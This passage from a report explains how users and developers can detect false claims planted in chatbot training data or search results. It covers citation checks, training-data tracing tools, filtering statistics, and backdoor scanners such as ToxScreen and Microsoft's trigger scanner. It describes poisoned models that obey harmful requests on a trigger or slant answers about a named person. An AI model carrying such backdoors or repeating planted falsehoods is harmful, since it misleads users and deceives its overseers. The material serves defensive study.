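**2. A researcher can open every cited source and check the verb as well as the number.** An article may have the right court, company and year but report that the judges "ordered a review of" the licence, where the chatbot said "annulled". In that case the chatbot misreported an accurate source. If the article does report that the licence was annulled, the researcher can check who published it and whether it links to the ruling. A reader could have noticed that the fake think tank's website published 73 of its roughly 100 reports within two days, and that none named an author.

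Misleading citations are common even without a planted page. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scored citations from ten models on whether each source supported the answer and whether it was a suitable source for the question. Up to 90% of users encountered at least one misleading citation, though this doesn't mean that most citations were misleading. A planted page would probably score well on supporting the answer, because the chatbot repeats it accurately. The user therefore also has to ask whether the page is a suitable authority on what a court decided.

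**3. A user can ask the question with web search off, then on.** Each attempt needs a new conversation, because earlier answers become part of the model's input, and the test needs repeating, because answers vary by chance. If the false claim appears only with search on, it probably came from a web page. If it keeps appearing with search off, the model probably learned it in training, though not necessarily from a planted text. Some chatbots do not let users switch search off.

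**4. Rephrasing the question and removing its premise.** Models often go along with a false premise, so it is safer to ask "Has any court ruled on this company's licence, and what did it decide?" than "Why did the court annul the licence?" Asking more than once can also help expose invented details, which tend to change between attempts. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references and looked up 69,557 of them in publication databases. References that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for references it repeated. Repetition is thus a fair sign that a model learned something from its training data, but a model could also repeat a planted claim.

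**5. The user can ask in another language.** The court's own language is the best choice, especially with search on, because the model may then find local reports or the ruling itself. With search off, this is a weak check, because models' answers differ between languages for many reasons, and a model asked in another language can omit a true but obscure ruling as easily as a false one.

**6. Asking a model from another developer.** A different answer is a good reason to go back to the record. Matching answers are less informative than they seem, for reasons explained below.

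**7. Asking for a briefing as well as a direct answer.** A model that answers a direct question correctly may still use the false claim elsewhere. The researcher can ask for a short history of the company's dealings with regulators, without mentioning the ruling, and check whether the claim appears in different words, such as "after losing its licence".

The table gives the result to expect from each check.

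| Check | The claim is true | The model invented it | Someone planted it in training data | Someone planted it in search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official record | The ruling annuls the licence | No such ruling, or one that only orders a review | No such ruling, or one that only orders a review | No such ruling, or one that only orders a review |
| Cited sources | They lead to the ruling | They are missing, irrelevant or contradict the claim | None with search off; with search on, they may contradict the claim | They support the claim but do not lead to a ruling that does |
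| Search off, then on | Same answer, or the model knows only after searching | Details vary with search off; searching often removes the claim | The claim recurs with search off; searching may correct it | The claim appears only with search on |
| Rephrased question | Court, year and outcome stay the same | Details change or the claim disappears | The claim tends to recur, perhaps with altered details | The claim recurs when the search finds the same pages |
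| Another language | Same outcome, or the model does not know | Details often change | The claim may weaken or disappear | The claim may disappear if the search finds local sources |
| Another developer's model | It agrees or does not know | It usually disagrees or does not know | It may agree if it trained on the same text | It may agree if it finds the same pages |
| Briefing | Consistent with the ruling | The claim may be absent or different | The claim may appear even after a correct direct answer | The claim appears if the search finds the planted pages |

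These expectations are based on how training and search work, not on measured rates. A planted page may be in both a model's training data and today's search results, in which case the claim will appear with search on and off. An investigator also cannot use the table to tell a planted claim from an honest mistake on a web page. That requires evidence about the page's author, such as a contract or a group of sites with one hidden owner.

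### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of stating that the court annulled the licence when it did not. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three errors come from the same planted article, the models will tend to be wrong together. The chance that all three are wrong then rises from 0.1% to as much as 10%, even though each model is as accurate as before. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem is real, because a user rarely knows whether two chatbots drew on the same page, either in training or through a search.

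Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Choosing the best chatbot from each of two developers therefore does not guarantee independent answers.

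Some of this agreement may not come from shared training text, since one wrong option in a test is often more tempting than the others. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Between human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A forecast is a judgement about the future, so the figure cannot be applied directly to a court ruling, but it is another reason not to treat agreement among three chatbots as three independent confirmations.

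Agreement between models is better at ruling out invented references than planted ones, because two models seldom invent the same title. In Naser's study, 16.5% of the references that only one model gave matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. But the test included no planted references, and several models could give the same fake paper if they had all learned about it. Agreement also favours famous works. The real references that the models gave had typically been cited hundreds of times, so a minor ruling may be genuine even if only one model mentions it.

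Asking a second model may not expose a planted claim, because the claim might mislead that model too. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people were given six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. People who consulted more AI sources tended to answer more accurately, while those who visited more ordinary web pages did not. But the researchers had decided in advance which answers their chatbot would get wrong, so another chatbot was not especially likely to make the same mistakes. They had also chosen the wrong answers from common misleading search results, which may explain why searching the web did not help. A planted claim could make web searches misleading in the same way.

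### Searching open training data

For a few models, a user can search the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models with everything the model was trained on. The largest model it covered was trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool relies on infini-gram, a search engine for very large collections of text. Infini-gram prepares an index by taking every position in the corpus and sorting the positions alphabetically by the text that follows them. All occurrences of a phrase then sit next to each other, as words with the same first letters do in a dictionary, so the engine can find and count them without reading the whole corpus. OLMoTrace uses the index as follows:

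1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps those that are long and contain unusual words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and answer as a whole, and highlights the matching words.

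The search takes about four and a half seconds. For most pretraining documents, the user can also follow a link to the original web page. In the licence example, the researcher could ask an OLMo model the same question. If it also answered that the court annulled the licence, the tool might show the same sentence on a blog, and the researcher could then check who runs it.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as evidence for the claim. Common wording produces irrelevant matches, since a phrase like "The court annulled the licence" could come from articles about many other companies.

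The lack of a match proves even less, because the tool looks only for identical wording. If a model learned the claim from "judges struck down the operator's permit" and expressed it as "the court annulled the company's licence", the tool would not connect the two. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in a test on computer code. When the researchers renamed items in the code, OLMoTrace still did well on snippets of seven tokens, but it often failed to rank the true source first for those longer than 15, because the renaming broke them into short pieces that many documents shared. Paraphrasing probably causes the same problem in prose.

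Only the developer could use tools like these to trace an answer from ChatGPT or another commercial chatbot, because outsiders don't have the training data to index. They can search open corpora, but a match there does not show that the commercial model trained on the same page.

### Do sources and checks help people catch errors?

Links make people somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer, but most people do not open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from prepared AI answers. When a wrong answer came with no explanation, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it had no links and 68.2% if it had three. Adding an explanation raised agreement to 82.8% without links and 76.9% with them. Of the participants, 189 never clicked a link.

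The improvement from links may not carry over to planted claims. The links in that experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so a person who opened one could discover that the answer was wrong. A planted page would confirm the false answer. Participants also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%), but someone who writes a planted article carefully can avoid such contradictions.

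Other studies also find that users rarely check sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users gave references the most attention but clicked only about 12% of the time. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports that citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked the citations at random from other questions. People who checked the citations reported less trust. Links can therefore make a false claim more persuasive to someone who does not open them.

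The form of the evidence also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether AI-generated answers about three science articles were correct. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a second AI model. The final column of the table is calculated from the groups' average accuracy and acceptance rates, so its figures are approximate.

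| Evidence available | Average time for a correct judgement | Answers accepted as correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 41% |

The AI explanations saved time but left people much worse at noticing errors. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because the researchers told the second model to justify the answer it was given but told participants that it would check the answer. Still, a user who asks a chatbot to explain why a court annulled a licence gives it much the same instruction. For lists and summaries, people with the full article judged more accurately than those with the AI explanation, so a researcher checking a briefing should expect to read more than a few extracts.

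These results suggest that researchers should read the relevant paragraph of the ruling instead of asking a model to confirm it. Chatbot makers could help by showing that paragraph next to the answer, since *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that people engage more with sources shown in place than with links. But participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues judged only whether an answer matched a given article. If the article is planted, an extract from it won't reveal the falsehood.

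People are also poor judges of when to check. Yazan and colleagues found that whether an answer got checked depended mainly on the person. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, and those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected correct answers. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. A friendly tone also made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. A newsroom or law firm would probably do better to set a fixed rule, such as finding the official record for every ruling it intends to cite, than to rely on staff to notice a suspicious answer.

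None of these experiments tested planted claims about courts or agencies. They show how people handle wrong answers in general, and most participants were members of the public with little at stake. Lawyers and reporters may check more carefully, though the court cases involving invented citations show that some do not.

### What to record and whom to tell

A suspected case is useful to others only if they can try to reproduce it. The user should save these details before asking follow-up questions, because a chatbot's answers and the pages it finds can change within days:

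- the exact prompt, and any earlier messages in the conversation;
- the full answer, with the number of attempts and how many produced the claim;
- the date and time;
- the product and model version, as precisely as the service displays them;
- whether search was on, and any saved memory or custom instructions;
- the language of the question and the user's country;
- the address and a saved copy of every cited page;
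- the official record that contradicts the claim.

For the ferry company, the most useful entry might read, "Search off, 10 new conversations, claim appeared in 8; search on, 10 conversations, claim appeared in 3, no page cited in support." This would suggest that the model learned the claim in training. Only the developer could search the training data, so the report should go there first, through the chatbot's feedback form or the developer's support address.

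If the chatbot cited a planted page, the user should also report the page as spam to the search engine that lists it. False text in Wikipedia should be reported to its editors, who can correct it before the next copy is made for developers. If the pages seem to belong to a foreign state's campaign, the user can report them to a government body that monitors these campaigns, such as Viginum in France, which may be able to connect them with other pages.

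The court and the ferry company should hear about the claim too. The court can confirm what it decided, and the company may be losing customers because of an answer it has never seen. Each report should say that the claim is false and, unless there is evidence that someone planted it, that its origin is unknown. Anyone who publishes the case should put the correction in the same sentence as the claim, because a crawler may collect that page as well.

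## How can developers find planted claims before a model is released?

Developers can look for planted claims in the training data, the model's answers, its internal activity, and the differences between one version and the next. They have the data and the model's parameters, so they can run checks that users cannot. But most published methods are designed to detect backdoors that are activated by a trigger, and few have been tested on ordinary false statements about a court or an agency.

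### Checking the data before training

A check at this stage can remove a planted claim before any model learns it. The table lists four methods.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | The address, date and collection route of every document | All text from a source that later proves hostile | Planted text on a reputable site, and copies elsewhere |
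| Fixed copies with checksums | One saved copy of the dataset and a fingerprint of each file | Changes made after the copy | Anything already false when the copy was made |
| Separate treatment of comments | Software that recognises comment sections | False comments under a sound article | Sponsored articles and the attacker's own pages |
| Comparison of one page across crawls | At least two saved versions of the page | Text that users added between the two crawls | Pages saved only once, and text present from the start |

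Carlini and colleagues proposed the checksums, which some image datasets already use. Graf and colleagues suggest the other three but have not tested them. For the first, they suggest flagging pages that let people comment without an account, or giving those pages less weight in training.

Records of where each page came from make it easier to remove planted pages once they are discovered, though they don't show that a page is false. When reporters expose a group of front websites, a developer with good records can delete everything collected from those addresses, but copies collected from other sites would remain.

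Developers could delete all comments before extracting a page's text, or filter comments separately for quality or age. Deleting them is simpler, but it removes useful discussion, including readers' corrections of false articles. Comparing crawls also picks up honest comments, since busy pages gain them all the time, so a new comment is only a reason to look more closely.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, and using moderation tools that catch repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues point out that a few platforms, such as WordPress, run many of the sites with comment sections, so changing one platform could protect many pages.

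### Why most of a filter's alarms would be false

Even an accurate filter would mostly flag clean documents, because planted ones are so rare. Suppose a corpus contains a billion clean documents and 250 planted ones, the number that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. A filter catches all 250 and wrongly flags only 1% of the clean documents:

1,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000,000 false alarms

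250 ÷ 10,000,250 ≈ 0.0025%

Only about one in 40,000 flagged documents is planted. At one minute per document, a reviewer would need about 167,000 hours to check them all, or more than 80 years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be planted, the filter would have to wrongly flag only one in four million clean documents.

A developer could skip the review and delete everything the filter flags. Ordinary quality filters already discard most web pages, so losing another 1% of the corpus may matter little overall, but the deletions would be concentrated in particular subjects. A filter that looks for disputed claims about courts would probably delete a good deal of accurate legal commentary, along with the articles that correct the false claim. On an obscure subject, that could remove most of what the model would otherwise have learned.

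Narrowing the search first reduces false alarms. About 3.4% of the pages that Graf and colleagues scanned had comment sections, which would be 34 million in a billion. The same filter would wrongly flag 340,000 of them. If comparing two crawls then showed that only a tenth of these pages had new comments, 34,000 false alarms would remain, and about one alarm in 137 would be real. A team could review that many, but it would find the planted text only if the attacker had used comments and posted them between the two crawls.

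These numbers are illustrative, and they apply only if a filter can recognise a planted document. None of the filtering processes that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested could do this reliably. Developers might have more success looking for the same unusual claim on many unrelated sites within a short time, although real news also spreads that way.

### Checking answers against a reference database

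A developer can also leave the data alone and check what the model writes. Alber and colleagues, whose poisoned medical models gave more harmful answers, built such a check using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of terms joined by a relation. One entry might join a drug to a disease with the relation "treats". The check works roughly as follows:

1. Software picks out the medical statements in an answer and rewrites each one as two terms and a relation.
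2. It matches the terms to entries in the knowledge graph, allowing for differences in wording.
3. It flags a statement if the graph contains no such relation between the two terms.

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its sensitivity). Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged passages that were harmful), was 85.7%. The review gives the precision as 81.3%, but that would make the F1 score 86.3%, so one of its figures must be slightly wrong. Either way, about one in five flagged passages was harmless. That share would be higher in ordinary use if harmful passages were rarer there than in the test.

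Registers of laws, rulings and companies could serve the same purpose for some claims. Developers could use them to check whether a case exists, a statute has a third paragraph, or a ferry company still holds a licence. These are yes-or-no facts with official identifiers, so they may be easier to match than medical terms.

Claims about what a court decided are much harder to check, because judgments are long and few registers record whether the court "annulled" a licence or "ordered a review" of it. Someone would have to turn each ruling into relations of this kind. Lawyers would be slow and expensive, and a language model might misread the verb, which is the error the check is supposed to catch.

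Gaps in the record would also cause problems. The medical check treats a missing relation as suspicious, which makes sense if the graph covers most accepted medical knowledge. Many lower courts don't publish all their rulings, so the same rule would flag true statements about unpublished rulings. Laws also change, so each entry would need dates and labels like those the models in Gracia's study relied on. A register check is therefore probably best at catching false claims about whether something exists and whether it is still in force.

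### Searching a model for hidden triggers

Some developers build on models trained by other people and cannot inspect the original data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what these developers could still find. They made roughly 800 poisoned models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were obeying harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering in a gloomy tone, and writing negatively about one named person. In their tests, the defender knew which behaviour to look for and could inspect the model's parameters, but had no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

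In most of the models, 10% of the further training examples were poisoned, which is far more than an outsider could expect to add to a web corpus. The planted behaviours were probably easier to detect, then, than those from a real attack on pretraining.

Developers can look for a trigger with gradient search, which repeatedly changes a short string to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. This never found the planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

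Ranking candidate words worked better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 words, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked the words by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers used knowledge that a real defender would not have. They put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted each word where the trigger had appeared in training.

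A high rank can also be misleading. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random words made the model label a harmful request as safe, so it meant nothing that the trigger came first. In another test, so many other words worked that the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads with a second measurement. For attacks on refusals, it measures how strongly the wording of a prompt affects the parameters involved in refusing, and compares the result with and without the candidate word:

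suppression ratio = strength with the candidate ÷ strength without it

A planted trigger seems to bypass the model's usual way of refusing, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads but few of the real triggers.

Microsoft's scanner does not need the trigger on a list. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe it in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), and the company explains the steps in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026):

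1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally open a conversation. A poisoned model often responds with fragments of the examples used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger.
2. It looks for phrases that stand out in these fragments.
3. It tests whether each phrase affects the model as a trigger would. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and makes its answers nearly identical.
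4. It ranks the phrases and decides whether the model is likely to contain a backdoor.

The scanner need not recover the exact trigger phrase, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it also found working triggers for most of six models trained to write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

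Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. A public repository contains far more clean models than poisoned ones, so even with a low error rate, most alarms would be false.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Its effectiveness may also depend on how strongly a model has memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of such memorisation in their own backdoored model. The scanner looks for triggers, so it would miss a false claim that a model states without one.

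### Slanted answers about a named person

Negative treatment of a named person is the attack in the ToxScreen collection closest to misinformation, because any user can trigger it by asking an ordinary question. Hughes and colleagues trained models on neutral questions about Elon Musk paired with hostile answers. In the strongest version for each of the six models, between 55% and 100% of answers about Musk were negative, compared with at most 3% of answers to other questions. This comparison does not show how critical of Musk an unpoisoned model would be.

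The researchers call this the stealthiest attack they tested. A search for trigger words cannot find it, and neither can a defender who does not already suspect who the target is. They report no separate detection rate for it in their discussion of the results. A developer could test a list of names instead of random words, but the list would have to cover politicians, companies, courts and agencies around the world. A hostile answer would not prove poisoning, since the person may deserve the criticism. A false claim about a ruling could be even harder to notice, because it might not sound hostile.

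Planted behaviour sometimes spreads to similar subjects, which may help developers find it. One model learned to obey harmful requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. It also obeyed them when prompts mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. A developer who tested prompts mentioning other politicians could therefore have noticed the problem without knowing the intended target.

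Hughes and colleagues also found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points in models with a planted tone or slant, usually upward. Scores on three other benchmarks stayed within a few points. The researchers suggest watching TruthfulQA for signs of tampering, but they measured the shift against a matching model trained without the poisoned examples, which their scenario assumes a defender does not have. A developer comparing two of its own versions would be better able to detect a shift, although many innocent changes to the training data could also move the score.

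Haselhorst and colleagues use a second model for comparison. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should respond alike to ordinary questions but differ on the hidden behaviour, because the imitation was not trained on it. The researchers tested this with 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects and ranked the groups by how much the two models differed.

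One of the suspect models favoured economic redistribution, but only when a user claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. The method scored about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the relevant groups rank at the top and a random order would score about 0.31. The slant stood out much less than a backdoor that responded to enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On the more sensitive of two measures, the Harry Potter prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with 7 for the political-slant prompts.

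This method might miss a false claim that spread widely on the web, because if the supposedly clean model had trained on the same pages, both models would repeat the claim. Some of the prompts also have to be related to the subject of the planted claim. The researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That may be true for a popular subject like Harry Potter, but not for a minor ruling about a ferry licence.

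### Tracing a false answer to training examples

After a tester finds a false answer, the developer can try to trace it to the training documents behind it. This could show whether the claim came from one mistaken article or a group of related pages, and which documents to remove before retraining. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds training text with the same wording as a model's answer but misses sources the model has paraphrased.

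*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested whether software could find the source of a model's answer by its meaning. The researchers further trained nine open models on invented encyclopaedia articles, asked the models about them, and had the software rank the documents most likely to support each answer. Some documents were decoys about the same subject with the crucial fact removed. On average, the new method ranked 52.2% of the true sources in its top ten results, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search method. It missed nearly half even though all the sources were in the collection.

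A document can support a model's answer without having caused it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, try to measure influence more directly. They adjust the model slightly towards the answer, and separately away from it, then check which training examples have become easier or harder for the model to predict. The examples that change the most are probably the most closely connected to the answer. Their method outperformed earlier ones on models with known training data, but they describe finding the most influential examples as an open problem.

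Tracing should work best when a model has memorised a claim from a few documents. General knowledge comes from many sources, so the influence of each one is harder to separate. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes designing models so that each prediction passes through identifiable groups of training examples, which would make the sources easier to trace. Tracing a planted claim can start only after someone notices the false answer, but an investigator might then need to find only one document and could use it to look for others with the same owner or wording.

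### Testing every version on the same facts

A fixed panel of legal and institutional facts would look for false answers directly, without guessing a trigger. The developer would choose facts with an official record, test them at every checkpoint (a saved version of the model during training), and investigate any answer that changed. Since models can answer a direct question correctly and still use a false claim elsewhere, each fact needs several tests. For the made-up ferry company whose licence a court had sent back for review, they might be:

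| Test | Example | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What did the court decide about the licence? | The model says "annulled", or becomes less confident of the true answer |
| Summary | Write a short history of the company's dealings with regulators. | The text says that the company lost its licence |
| Decision | Can the company legally run its service next month? | The model says no because of the supposed ruling |

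For the direct question, the developer can also measure how strongly the model prefers the truth. Churina and colleagues did this at each checkpoint by comparing the likelihoods of the two answers:

preference = log(probability of the true answer) − log(probability of the false answer)

If one version of a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the false one 0.1, its preference for the true answer is log(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.8. If the next version gives them 0.4 and 0.2, the preference falls to about 0.7. The model would still usually answer correctly, but the drop is a reason to inspect its recent training data. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so the change between versions is more useful than the score itself.

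Frequent testing during training can also narrow down the source of a planted claim, because a model's answers can change abruptly, as they did in the experiments by Churina and colleagues. If the answers change suddenly between two checkpoints, a developer who has recorded the order of the training data can first search the text the model received between them. Earlier text may also have contributed to the change.

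False alarms are less of a problem when testing a panel of facts than when searching a corpus. A panel of 2,000 facts with three tests each produces 6,000 results. If 1% are wrong by chance, the developer has 60 to check against official records, which a small team could do in days. Each entry needs a date and a source, because the law may have changed since the last version. The developer must also keep the panel out of the training data, or the model may learn the expected answers while still getting other facts wrong.

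A panel can test only a small share of the facts an attacker might target. If an attacker could plausibly target any of ten million facts, a random panel of 2,000 would include the targeted one 0.02% of the time. Developers can improve the odds by choosing likely targets, such as disputed elections, pending lawsuits and companies in bitter competition, and by including smaller languages. Even so, the panel would probably miss most attacks on obscure rulings, and developers may first learn of these from a complaint by the court or a user.

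### What can a developer do after finding one?

The most thorough remedy is to remove the planted documents and retrain the model. Graf and colleagues warn that poisoned pretraining data may require retraining from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. If the false text entered during continued pretraining, the developer could restore the model saved before that stage and repeat only that stage. Either remedy depends on finding all the planted documents, because a model retrained on a corpus that still contains half of them might learn the claim again.

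Training on true statements takes fewer resources, but the developer should repeat the summary and decision tests afterwards. In the capitals experiments, one model corrected this way could no longer use the facts in decisions.

Researchers have also tried changing the model's internal activity. Churina and colleagues reversed up to 56.8% of the false preferences by copying in activity from a clean model. This helps show where a falsehood takes effect, but a developer with a clean model could release that one instead. Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to stop the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the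 switch.

Deleting parts of a model is a poor way to remove a planted tone. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components, the share of strongly negative answers fell from 46% to about 26%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 58% to about 44%. When they removed 90%, the model scored no better than chance on the test, and the share of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%. The planted tone seems to be spread through the model at least as widely as its general abilities.

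Backdoors are sometimes easier to remove. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a specialised form of training that reduced them without knowledge of the trigger. Microsoft's scanner does not repair the models it flags, so AI News suggests that a company should mainly expect to discard them.

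Retrieval is the quickest fix. The developer can have the system look up the official record and add it to the prompt before the model answers. In the bushfire experiment, accurate text in the prompt removed the false arrest claim, but not all the wrong numbers. The falsehood stays in the model and may return when the system does not search or finds the wrong page. Anyone who has downloaded an open model may also run it without the added search, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Retrieval is therefore best used to protect users while the developer prepares a corrected version.

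### What do laws and standards require?

The EU AI Act addresses tampered training data mainly in its rules for high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Tools that help judges research facts and law count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that a lawyer consults does not. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply to systems such as the judges' tools from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

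The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. The summary has to name the most heavily used web domains but not individual pages. It might show that a developer used a large forum, but it would not reveal 250 planted comments on it.

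NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance. Its advice on poisoning includes filtering the data and using cryptographic hashes to check that downloaded files have not changed, but neither measure establishes that a statement is true.

Developers' documents cover hidden behaviour and harmful content more than factual tampering. Microsoft says it tested its scanner on clean models and models with planted backdoors, and recommends combining such scans with secure development, adversarial testing and monitoring after release. Neither Microsoft's account nor OpenAI's summary of its training data describes a test of whether a new version has started to misstate a law, a ruling or a company's record.
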